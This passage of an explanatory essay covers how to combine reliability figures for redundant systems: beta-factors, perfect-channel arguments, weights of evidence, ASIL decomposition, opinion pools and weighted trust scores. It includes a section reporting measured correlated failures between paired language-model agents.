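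These results assume that all the programs come from the same pool of possible programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to channels that engineers develop by different methods, so that each channel has its own pattern of hard demands. Rushby gives their formula in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, a talk on joint work with Littlewood:

P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(θA, θB),

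where *p*A and *p*B are the failure rates of the two channels. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both, but it can also be negative. A camera may struggle in a dim aisle and a laser scanner with shiny wrapping. If neither has trouble where the other does, the pair will fail together less often than the product. This is the best argument for choosing different methods deliberately, instead of hiring two teams and hoping that they think differently. As Rushby notes, though, the covariance is hard to estimate, so it rarely yields a number that an assessor can use.

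Testing can also change the pattern of failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar effect in their own results, where compilers and tests might have caught one person's unusual mistakes but missed misconceptions that many people share.

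### Common causes and the beta-factor

A flat battery, a flooded cabinet or a bad software update can disable every channel at once, regardless of how difficult the demand is. So can the mechanism that chooses between the channels. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two computers monitored and controlled the aircraft's fuel. Both had reported faults, and one could no longer send data to the rest of the aircraft, but the selection logic rated that one healthier and put it in control. Further backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel, and the crew landed at Amsterdam.

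Reliability engineers often allow for such events with a beta-factor, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for nuclear plants. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that come from causes common to all the channels. If each channel fails with probability *p*, common causes account for β*p* of that, and the rest is independent. For two channels,

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and β is 0.1, common causes make both fail together once in 10,000 demands, while independent failures coincide less than once in a million. Almost all the risk of losing both channels therefore comes from the tenth of failures that share a cause. Adding a third or fourth channel of the same kind can't reduce the rate at which all the channels fail together below once in 10,000 demands. Spending the money on separate power supplies and cable routes would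 reduce the risk more, because it lowers β.

Engineers estimate β from failure records when they have them. Otherwise they use checklists that score how well a design separates its channels, which for hardware often give a β of a few per cent. The checklist estimates rest on judgement, even though a formula produces the number, and I would not expect a checklist written for cabinets and cables to suit two neural networks trained on the same data.

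The beta-factor also assumes that a common cause always defeats every channel, but a hard demand may defeat only some of them. In the Eckhardt and Lee example, a β of about 0.09 reproduces the joint failure rate of 0.001 for two programs. For three programs, the same β gives about 0.0009, roughly nine times the correct figure of 0.0001. Records of pairs alone therefore aren't enough to predict how a larger group will behave.

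### Dependence between failures and dependence between beliefs

So far we have assumed that the failure rates are known. In practice an assessor is unsure of them, and that uncertainty can create a second kind of dependence.

Suppose one contractor built both channels of a system. The assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the contractor is careful, in which case each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and a 10% chance that the contractor is careless, in which case each fails on one in ten. Whichever is true, the channels fail independently. The assessor's average failure rate for each channel is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, and squaring it gives about 0.00012. The correct probability that both fail on the next demand is

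0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.001,

more than eight times as high.

The arithmetic is the same as for hard demands, but the remedy is different. An audit could resolve the doubt about the contractor, and multiplying the two rates would then be correct, whereas nothing the assessor learns about the contractor will make a hard demand easy. The service records will also differ. If hard demands cause a joint failure rate of 0.001, joint failures will occur at about that rate for as long as the system runs. If the 0.001 comes from doubt about the contractor, the real rate is either one in a million or one in a hundred, and a few hundred demands will probably show which.

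### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this distinction to justify multiplication in one special case. They consider systems like those that shut down nuclear reactors, where either of two channels can do the job. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

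Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and let *p*B be the probability that B is imperfect. One way to interpret *p*B is to imagine all the channels that the same development process might have produced, and to ask what share of them would contain a fault. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The chance of system failure is then at most

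*p*A × *p*B.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because a channel's perfection doesn't vary from demand to demand. If A has just failed, the demand was probably hard, and a merely reliable B would be more likely to fail on it too. But a hard demand can't make a perfect channel imperfect, so when both probabilities are known, A's failure is no evidence about whether B is perfect.

The claim has to be that B is perfect. A proof that B meets its specification is not enough by itself, since the specification may be wrong in exactly the situations where A fails.

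That deals with dependence between failures, but the assessor doesn't know *p*A and *p*B, and doubts about them may go together. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels may be wrong. Rushby's solution is to collect every such worry into one number, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and to assume that the system then fails for certain. If the remaining beliefs about the two channels are independent, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about

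*C* + *P*A × *P*B,

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average values for the two probabilities. Rushby's illustration takes 0.001 for A, which statistical testing can support, 0.001 for B, from a machine-checked proof, and 0.00001 for *C*. The total is 0.000011. Ten-elevenths of it is *C*.

So the argument still needs a defence of *C*, the number with the least evidence. *C* has to cover wrong requirements and, in Rushby's treatment, compiler errors. He spends more effort on *P*B than on *C*. He thinks the most likely flaw in a proof is that people formalised the wrong property, and he assigns most of the 0.001 to it. The proof software then needs only about a 0.9999 probability of being sound. He calls this undemanding, though he also reports that HOL Light, a proof checker with a core of about 400 lines, had two soundness bugs.

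Adding a second channel also makes false shutdowns more likely, because either channel can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong, and the chances of that add up instead of multiplying. False alarms are tolerable if they only warn a pilot, but not if they reboot the cockpit displays in flight.

Later papers work on the remaining weaknesses. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) looks for cautious bounds for the same kind of system. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

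On the warehouse vehicle, the emergency stop is the natural choice for channel B. The claim that it cuts the motor whenever the bumper touches something is a claim of perfection, and the manager's doubt about it is 0.01. If obstacle avoidance fails on one approach in 1,000, the chance that both protections fail on a given approach is at most 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, plus *C*. But on a ramp where the vehicle keeps rolling without its motor, the emergency stop wouldn't halt it even if the circuit worked. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the site has such a ramp and that obstacle avoidance can't cope with it either, *C* is 0.001, a hundred times as large as the product.

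### Language-model agents that share a model

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun experimenting with them again. But the same model often writes all the versions, and when one agent does a job and another checks it, both agents often use the same model too.

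In August 2026, three independent researchers posted *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint that measures how often such pairs fail together. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 small retail and finance tasks, which they call missions, involving matters such as refund rules, order totals and transaction limits. The first agent passed its work to the second, and ordinary code, with no language model involved, checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The researchers registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before they collected the results.

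The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a mid-sized model. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same company in another 6,000, and a model from Google in the rest.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Product | Share of failed missions where both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
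| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. If a mission needed only one agent to succeed, multiplying the failure rates would have predicted success on 85% of missions, but the actual figure was 64%. If it needed both, multiplying the success rates would have predicted 38%, but the actual figure was 60%. The preprint's warnings about overstated safety apply to the redundant arrangement, where one success is enough. When every agent has to succeed, the preprint's own mathematics shows that multiplying the success rates gave too low a figure.

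Shared weaknesses are also hard to detect in a chain, because bad work by the first agent can make the second agent fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller trials in which the agents never saw each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still failed together on about 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed, so passing on bad work can't be the main explanation for these joint failures.

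In the table's last column, a model from a different company looks like a worse partner than one from the same company, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's higher failure rate. The smaller model often failed alone, which lowers the share of joint failures whether or not the failures are linked. They prefer the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio is 1 if the agents fail independently. It was about 784 for the same model, 131 for the same company and 107 for a different company, and the difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Changing the model helped, but the agents were still far from independent. Since the two agents in each pair faced the same missions, differences in difficulty of the kind that Eckhardt and Lee described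 may account for much of the remaining dependence.

They acknowledge that they chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the data, though the measure they had registered also showed more dependence with the same model. Other weaknesses are more serious. They tested only one model for each alternative, and the substitute from the same company was less capable as well as different, so the results don't support a general rule about suppliers. The same people wrote the agents' requirements and the code that scored them. None of the main trials used a leading model.

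A side trial with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, gives some idea of what happens as failures become rarer. Of 1,901 missions, the first agent failed on 33 and the second on 113. Both failed on 33, which is only 29% of the missions where either failed, but about 17 times the number expected if their failures were independent. The agents worked in a chain, so the first agent's errors may have caused some of the second's. Even so, the trial shows that an overlap of 90% can't be assumed for other pairs.

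Bhardwaj and colleagues summarise other work from 2026. In a study by McDonnell and colleagues, three conventional machine-learning programs sorted network intrusions and hospital readmissions, and erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. More than half of the errors (57.2%) occurred when the programs agreed, so agreement was not a safe sign that they were right. Huang and colleagues found shared blind spots among agents built on the same underlying model, but did not measure them.

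### A floor from measured joint outcomes

The Fréchet interval needs no assumption about dependence, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four copies of Mistral Small in another trial, its lower bound was zero. They raise the lower bound by using records of which agents succeeded together.

Suppose each of three channels succeeds on 60% of demands, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The demands where A and B both succeed and those where A and C both succeed all lie within the 60% where A succeeds. Their shares add up to 93%, so the two sets must overlap on at least 33% of demands. All three channels succeed where the sets overlap, so they succeed together on at least 33% of demands, however their failures depend on each other. From the individual success rates alone, the lower bound would be zero.

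Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations, each with an unknown probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds, and put a margin of error around each of these 14 rates. They then compute the lowest probability that all four agents succeed, across every set of 16 probabilities that fits within the margins. The true probabilities are among these sets whenever the margins contain the true rates, so the result is a valid lower bound at 95% confidence.

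On 717 missions, the success rates of single agents and pairs put a lower bound of 24.6% on the chance that all four agents succeed together. Adding the rates for groups of three raised that bound to 41.2%. All four agents actually succeeded together on 53.3% of missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from the margins of error in the 14 measured rates. If those rates were exact, they would put the chance between 52.7% and 53.4%.

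The method is most useful when nobody has run all the components on the same demands. In this example all four controllers had been run on the same missions, and counting the missions on which all four succeeded gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct count when such data exist. The method would suit a manager whose teams had tested the controllers in overlapping groups of two or three but never all at once. The computation it needs also grows quickly, because every extra component doubles the number of combinations.

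A more familiar approach is to fit a statistical model of dependence to the pair records and calculate the system figure from that. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case with three channels where the usual model matched every single-channel and pair rate exactly, but put the chance that all three succeed at 0.392 when it was 0.330. They also calculated a lower bound from the fitted model, which should have been at or below the true figure in about 95% of runs. It was in 36% of runs with 250 demands and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the margin around the wrong estimate. The lower bound from joint outcomes was at or below the true figure in every run.

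Either kind of bound applies only to the missions, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced the records. If a supplier updates one of the models, the manager has to measure again.

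## Quantities that can be added, and what their sums mean

Adding component figures is sound when the total measures something and the assumptions behind that measure hold. The five warehouse confidences add up to 4.77, which is the expected number of true claims among the five, not a probability. The manager can convert the totals of some other quantities, such as failure rates and the logarithms of probabilities, into a probability for the system.

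### Expected counts

Give each claim a score of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A claim held at 0.90 has an expected score of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0, or 0.90. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values of its terms, however the terms depend on one another, so the expected number of true claims is

0.99 + 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 4.77.

Mathematicians call this linearity of expectation. If a company ran many projects with calibrated confidences like these, about 4.77 claims per project would turn out true on average.

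The sum of the confidences in individual claims doesn't determine the confidence in the system claim, which requires all of them to hold. The textbook author Hillier represents a system that needs all its components by the product of their scores, where 1 means working and 0 means failed, so a single zero makes the whole system fail. When claims are scored the same way, the expected value of the product is the probability that every claim holds. For the warehouse vehicle, that probability can be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.90, depending on how the doubts overlap. If it is 0.77, exactly four of the five claims hold in the remaining cases. If it is 0.90, an average of 2.7 hold in the remaining cases. The expected number of claims that hold is 4.77 either way.

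The gap can be much wider in a larger system. If there are a hundred controllers and we have 0.99 confidence in the claim about each one, the expected number of true claims is 99, however the claims depend on each other. The probability that all hundred are true is 0.37 if the claims are independent, and 0.99 if they are either all true or all false. It is zero if exactly one claim must be false, as in the lottery paradox.

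Expected counts are useful for planning. A manager with forty claims, each held at 0.95, should expect two to be false and can set aside time to repair two controllers. The expected count is the sum of the doubts, and it stays exact even when it exceeds one and no longer limits the probability that at least one claim is false. The manager still needs to consider dependence between the claims, because it affects how far the actual number of false claims may be from the expected number. If all forty claims rely on one assumption, there could be a 95% chance of no repairs and a 5% chance of forty.

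### Logarithms of confidences

Logarithms turn products into sums, so when claims are independent, the negative logarithms of their confidences add. For the five controllers, using natural logarithms, the sum is

0.010 + 0.020 + 0.051 + 0.051 + 0.105 ≈ 0.238,

and e to the power −0.238 is 0.788, the same figure as before. If the claims are dependent, the manager can take the logarithms of the conditional probabilities in the chain rule instead. For steering and obstacle avoidance with a shared camera, the sum is 0.051 + 0.073 = 0.124, which converts back to 0.884.

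The sum makes it easy to compare the controllers' contributions. Obstacle avoidance accounts for 0.105 of the 0.238, or 44%. The total is close to the sum of doubts, 0.23, because the negative logarithm is close to the doubt when confidence is high. For a claim held at 0.95, the negative logarithm is 0.051 and the doubt is 0.05. The difference grows as confidence falls, and at a confidence of 0.50 the negative logarithm is 0.69 and the doubt is 0.50.

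In a system where any one controller suffices, the manager adds the negative logarithms of the doubts. Base 10 is convenient because each unit represents a factor of ten. The five doubts give 2.0 + 1.7 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 = 7.3, so the doubt about the system is 10 to the power −7.3, or 0.00000005. This calculation also requires independence.

### Failure rates

A part with a constant failure rate λ survives for a time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). The negative logarithm of that probability is λ*t*, so for parts that run for the same time, adding the negative logarithms amounts to adding the failure rates. PTC's *Reliability Prediction Basics*, a software vendor's guide, derives the sum of rates from the product of reliabilities this way.

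Suppose the emergency-stop circuit has a bumper switch with a rate of 4 failures per million hours, two relays with a rate of 2 each, and 20 soldered joints with a rate of 0.1 each. If the circuit needs every part to work, its failure rate is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 per million hours. The chance that it survives a year of continuous running, 8,760 hours, is e^(−0.0876), or about 92%.

Engineers call this parts-count prediction. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), better known as MIL-HDBK-217F, has tables of failure rates for generic parts. For each kind of part, an engineer looks up the failure rate, multiplies it by a quality factor and by the number of such parts, and then adds up the results. The handbook recommends this method for bids and early designs, when the engineer knows roughly which parts the equipment will contain but not how much stress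 each will be under.

PTC's *Generic Parts Count Method* lists the assumptions that failure rates stay constant and that parts fail independently. The US standards institute NIST also assumes that the first failure brings down the system. Adding the failure rates of two parts that back each other up would therefore be wrong, because the system can survive the loss of either.

The US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) states that the rule holds whatever pattern failures follow over time. This is correct at any given moment if failures are independent, but when the parts' failure rates change with age, so does the total. The defence handbook deals with this for small motors, whose bearings wear out, by averaging the failure rate over a chosen period and requiring a new motor at the end of it. In its worked example, a motor averages 9.0 failures per million hours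 over 4,000 hours. If the owner kept the motor for 8,000 hours, the same formula would give about 15, and a system total that used 9.0 would be too low.

Dependence between parts matters less when adding failure rates. If technicians replace each part when it fails, the sum is the expected number of part failures per hour, whether or not the failures are independent. The number of system failures may be lower. Suppose three parts each fail four times per million hours, always because of the same power surges. The rates add up to 12, but the system stops only four times, so the sum overestimates the system's failure rate.

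The larger errors come from the rates themselves and from causes of failure that don't appear on a parts list. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, cite two surveys in which parts caused only 16% and 22% of the failures in electronic systems. Design, manufacturing, software and other causes accounted for the rest. In such systems, even if every part's rate were exact, their sum would be only about a fifth of the system's failure rate.

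In another survey they cite, of US defence systems, the predicted mean time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated one. Missing causes alone probably can't explain a factor of 218, and they can't explain predictions that were too low. In a 1987 test of radios from nine vendors, one radio predicted to run 2,000 hours between failures ran 51, while another predicted to run 2,304 hours ran 6,903. The predictions were therefore little help even for ranking the vendors.

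Peter and colleagues want the Department of Defense to cancel the handbook and instead use models of the physical processes that make parts fail, so they had reason to collect its worst results. The textbook chapter *Reliability Analysis During the Design Phase (Nonrepairable Elements up to System Failure)* is more favourable, reporting that an experienced engineer's predictions often agree with field data within a factor of two. Both accounts may be right if experienced engineers adjust the rates to suit the equipment. Adding the rates is correct when the assumptions behind it hold, so the dispute is about whether the rates are accurate and constant.

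### Weights of evidence

Managers sometimes have several pieces of evidence about a single claim, such as a simulation and a track test that both support the steering claim. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "weight of evidence" for the quantity that can be added in this situation.

Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, begins with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by

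P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false),

known as the Bayes factor or, in simple cases, the likelihood ratio. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this factor, so the initial log-odds plus the weight equals the final log-odds.

Suppose the steering controller has a 0.90 chance of passing the simulation if the claim about it is true and a 0.10 chance if the claim is false. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a pass on the track test has the same ratio and the claim starts at even odds, the odds after both passes are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and the probability of the claim is 81/82, or 0.988. Turing measured the weight of evidence in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Each pass has a weight of about 9.54 decibans, and the two weights add up to about 19.08.

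Now suppose the second report is a copy of the first. Anyone who has seen the first report already knows what the copy contains, whether or not the claim is true. The copy's ratio is therefore 1, its weight is zero, and the probability stays at 0.9. Treating the copy as new evidence would make the probability that the claim is false about eight times too small. Good's general rule, which covers both cases, is to add the weight of the first item to the weight of the second *given the first*.

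The separate weights add if the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. The second condition is often harder to meet. Suppose both steering tests miss the same faults, so a controller that doesn't meet its requirement passes either both tests or neither. If the claim is true, the chance of two passes is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. If it is false, the chance is 0.10 instead of the 0.01 that independence would give. The combined ratio is 8.1, and the probability of the claim after two passes is 0.89, slightly lower than after one. The second pass lowers the probability because a bad controller that has passed once is certain to pass again, while a good one still has a 10% chance of failing.

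Good notes that the condition usually requires both the claim and its negation to be simple hypotheses, meaning that each fixes the probability of every result. His example compares a fair die with a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. Each six adds about 3 decibans in favour of the loaded die, each other number subtracts about 1 deciban, and the total is the sum over all throws. But "the steering controller does not meet its requirement" is not a simple hypothesis, because it covers every fault the controller might have, and some faults are much harder to detect than others.

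Weights also have to be combined with a starting probability. If the steering claim began at 0.1 instead of 0.5, two independent passes would raise it only to 0.9. The starting probability must not already include the evidence the assessor is about to add. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) gives the example of a juror who treats the fact that someone is on trial as a sign of guilt. The evidence in court overlaps with the reasons for the trial, so the juror would count some of it twice.

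Assessors who pool their confidences can also count a shared starting confidence twice. Suppose two assessors start at 0.8, or odds of 4, and each reaches 0.9, or odds of 9, after seeing separate evidence. Each has multiplied the odds by 2.25. If the evidence is conditionally independent, the combined odds are 4 × 2.25² = 20.25, and the confidence is 0.953. Multiplying their final odds would count the initial odds twice and give a confidence of 0.988.

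Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to multiply the doubts (one minus the confidence) for independent lines of evidence. This makes sense if each confidence is the chance that a line of evidence establishes the claim, because one success is enough, but not if it is the probability of the claim given that evidence. For example, if a claim starts at a probability of 0.5 and each of two items of evidence leaves it there, neither item supports the claim, but multiplying the doubts would raise the confidence to 0.75.

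The manager also shouldn't add log-odds for different controllers. Adding them for the five warehouse confidences would give odds of nearly 16 million to one, or a confidence of 0.99999994, although the probability that all five claims hold can't exceed 0.90. Adding weights of evidence combines support for a single claim, so the manager should use it to work out each controller's confidence before combining those confidences.

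People's judgements of weight are imprecise, and Good suggests representing each one by a normal distribution, because the sum of independent normal quantities is also normal. If each steering test weighs 9.5 decibans with a standard deviation of 3, the total has a standard deviation of about 4.2. The range within one standard deviation of the total corresponds to confidences from 0.97 to 0.995.

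Evidence can also mislead people who weigh it correctly. Turing showed that when the weight of evidence follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value. A set of tests with an expected weight of 9 decibans in favour of the true hypothesis therefore has a standard deviation of about 9, and favours a false hypothesis about one time in six.

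### Integrity levels

Car makers combine safety levels in a way that looks like addition but doesn't use probabilities. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assigns safety requirements an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D demanding the most rigorous development. ISO (2018) covers decomposition, which lets developers replace one requirement with redundant requirements at lower levels. According to *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, an unofficial guide from Delegation Risk Framework, a level D requirement can become two at level B, or one at C and one at A.

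Suppose a power-steering system has a level D requirement never to turn the wheels without a command from the driver. One processor could check every command before it reaches the motor, and another could monitor the motor and cut its power if it moves without a command. Developers could then build each safeguard to level B.

If we number the levels from 1 for A to 4 for D, the permitted splits are 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 1 = 4. These would be sums of logarithms if each level reduced the chance of failure by a factor of ten, as the levels in IEC 61508 roughly do. Two level 2 functions that each fail on at most one demand in 100 would, if independent, fail together on at most one in 10,000, which is good enough for level 4. But if a tenth of each function's failures come from a common cause, both could fail on about 10.8 demands in 10,000. That rate is only good enough for level 2, so adding the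 second function has not raised the level.

The unofficial guide explains the automotive rule in the same way, by multiplying two failure probabilities of one in 10,000 to get one in 100 million. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by participants in the development of the standard, instead explains that decomposition concerns systematic failures, which result from mistakes in specification or design, and does not lower the level that hardware needs for random failures. It also reports that companies' use of the method doesn't always fit the standard's intent. The ASIL letters rank requirements by rigour, but they don't give the probability that a design contains a mistake. The "addition" is therefore an agreed engineering rule that can't be derived from the laws of probability.

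The rule also applies only to redundant requirements. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that each requirement must be able to achieve the safety goal on its own, and that developers must assign the requirements to sufficiently independent parts of the system. Otherwise both requirements inherit the original level. A developer who splits D into B and B but can't justify the independence has to meet level D for both requirements. Two level B controllers don't satisfy a level D requirement if the vehicle needs both to work.

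Independence is stronger than what the standard calls freedom from interference. The consultancy exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* quotes the 2011 edition, which defines interference as a failure that spreads from a part with a lower level, or none, to one with a higher level and violates a safety requirement. Two processors might never disturb each other but still share a power supply that can disable both. Developers look for such links in a dependent failure analysis. An anonymous notebook, also titled *ASIL Decomposition*, describes this as finding what could cause a shared failure, tracing how each cause could affect both parts, and identifying measures that would stop it. Different processors and programming languages may help, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that separately written software fails independently.

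The Eclipse Foundation's *Validation*, part of a framework for assessing trust in software, bases the level of a whole system on evidence about that system rather than directly combining the levels of its components. Projects that use the framework also can't reuse a supplier's confidence scores unchanged, because the scores have to reflect the new setting.

### Comparing the sums

The table includes the sum of doubts for comparison.

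| Quantity | Meaning of the total | Assumptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences | expected number of true claims | none about dependence | 4.77 out of 5 |
| Doubts | expected number of false claims, and an upper limit on doubt about an all-needed system | none about dependence | 0.23 |
| Negative logarithms of confidences | negative logarithm of the probability that all claims hold | independent claims | 0.238, or a probability of 0.788 |
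| Negative logarithms of doubts | negative logarithm of the probability that all claims are false | independent claims | 7.3 in base 10, or a probability of 0.00000005 |
| Failure rates | failure rate of an all-needed system | constant rates and independent failures | 10 per million hours, or 92% survival for a year |
| Weights of evidence | change in the log-odds of one claim | items independent given the claim and given its negation | 19.1 decibans, from 0.5 to 0.988 |
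| Automotive integrity levels | level of the original requirement | redundant requirements on sufficiently independent parts | B and B, or C and A, in place of D |

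## Weighted averages and composite trust scores

Dividing the 4.77 expected true claims by five gives 0.954, the average of the warehouse confidences. This is the share of the claims we should expect to hold, not the chance that the vehicle is safe. Many trust scores use a weighted average, which multiplies each figure by a weight before adding, so that some parts count for more than others. The weights sum to one. The meaning of a weighted average depends on its weights, which have a clear meaning in three cases.

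### One controller acts at a time

Imagine a vehicle that switches between two controllers. One handles the marked lanes and deals with 80% of demands, and the other handles the open floor and deals with 20%. The lane controller succeeds on 95% of the demands it gets, and the open-floor controller on 90%. By the law of total probability, the chance that the next demand goes well is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.94.

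The weights are shares of use, so the manager can check them against the vehicle's logs. The calculation doesn't assume independence, because only one controller acts on each demand.

The weighted average is accurate only if the weights are shares of demands rather than time. A vehicle might spend 95% of its day in the lanes and still meet a fifth of its demands on the open floor. The success rates also have to describe the demands that each controller really gets. If the vehicle switches to the open-floor controller mainly when the floor is crowded, that controller may succeed on only 80% of its demands, and the result drops from 0.94 to 0.92. The switch is also a component, so its errors have to be counted. If it picks the right controller on 99% of demands and a wrong choice always ends in failure, the result drops from 0.94 to 0.931.

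The average also applies only to a single demand. Over a whole shift the vehicle will use both controllers, so a claim that nothing goes wrong during the shift requires both to work. If the manager is 95% confident that the lane controller never fails and 90% confident that the other never does, the chance that both claims hold is at most 0.90, regardless of how often each controller is used.

### Several assessors judge one claim

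The second use of an average is to combine opinions. If two assessors give the obstacle-avoidance claim 0.95 and 0.80, and the manager gives the first twice the weight of the second, the weighted average is 0.90. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, describe linear pooling, or weighted averaging, as by far the most popular way to combine probability forecasts. But they prove that if the forecasts are calibrated and differ from one another, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from zero and one.

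The steering tests from the discussion of weights of evidence show why. A claim starts at even odds, and each of two calibrated assessors runs a separate test that moves their confidence to 0.9 after a pass or 0.1 after a failure. When both tests pass, the average is 0.9, but 98.8% of such claims are true. When both fail, the average is 0.1, but only 1.2% are true. The average is too close to 0.5 in both cases because it doesn't count the second test as additional evidence. If both assessors had instead read the same report of a single passed test, 0.9 would be correct.

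*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* reports that the linear pool tends to become underconfident as forecasters' opinions become more diverse. It proposes trimming the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging, which isn't much use to a manager with two or three assessors.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and then apply the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution to the result. The function has two parameters, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to 2 gives 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which raises an average of 0.9 to 0.972 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The steering example needs both parameters to be about 2.7.

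*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) points out that those parameters have to be estimated from past forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, but safety assessors may have only a few dozen. Those come from projects where the assessors shared more or less of their evidence than they do now, and the right correction depends on how much they share. When the assessors are overconfident, plain averaging may do better than a fitted curve, because the underconfidence it introduces partly cancels their overconfidence.

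When assessors have each judged several claims, the order of calculation affects the result. For example, one assessor might give two independent claims 0.9 each and another might give them 0.5 each, with equal weights. Averaging the figures for each claim and then multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Multiplying each assessor's figures and then averaging gives (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. If the weights are the chances that each assessor is right, 0.53 is correct, because whoever is right about one claim is also right about the other. The claims then share a source of doubt, as they did when one contractor of unknown quality built both channels.

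### The score expresses preferences

A manager choosing a vehicle might score each model on speed (pallets moved per hour), quietness and price, from 0 for the worst model on offer to 100 for the best. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, one point of speed is worth 2.5 points of quietness. The weights reflect how much of one quality the manager would give up to gain another, not any fact about the vehicles.

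Such weights depend on the range each scale covers. If the slowest model goes out of production and the range of speeds halves, each point of speed stands for half as many pallets. To keep the same preferences, the manager has to lower the weight on speed from 0.5 to about 0.33 and raise the others in proportion. Knowing that speed matters most is therefore not enough to set its weight, because the weight also depends on how large a difference in speed the scale covers.

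Even with fixed scales, a weighted sum can't represent every set of preferences. The main condition is preferential independence, which the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The rate at which someone would trade one attribute for another must not depend on the levels of the rest. This condition is reasonable for speed, quietness and price, but it fails for safety controllers that back each other up. A better emergency stop is worth a lot if obstacle avoidance is poor, but very little if obstacle avoidance almost never lets the vehicle touch anyone.

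The manager can avoid this problem by using the structure formula to calculate a single chance of injury from the safety controllers, then scoring that chance alongside speed and price. The total still ranks the vehicles rather than giving a probability, so comparing it with a required confidence of 0.9 would be meaningless.

### Compensation and dilution

Outside these three cases, averaging lets a good component make up for a bad one that the system can't do without. For example, if a vehicle needs all five of its controllers, and four are at 0.99 and the fifth is at 0.10, the average is 0.812. The chance that all five claims hold is 0.096 if they are independent, and at most 0.10 under any form of dependence.

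A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the figures it combines. If a system needs every claim to hold, the chance of that can't exceed the lowest figure, so the average is never too low and is usually too high. If the system needs only one claim to hold, the chance of that can't be less than the highest figure, so the average is never too high. Changing the weights can change the size of the error but not its direction.

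Adding components can raise the average without making the system safer. Suppose the developer of the vehicle with the 0.10 controller adds an unnecessary horn, with 0.999 confidence that it sounds. The average rises from 0.812 to 0.843. Five such additions bring it to 0.906, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. By contrast, the chance that all the claims hold can only stay the same or fall as claims are added. Splitting the claim about a good controller into several easy claims also raises the average, and a developer might do this without meaning to cheat.

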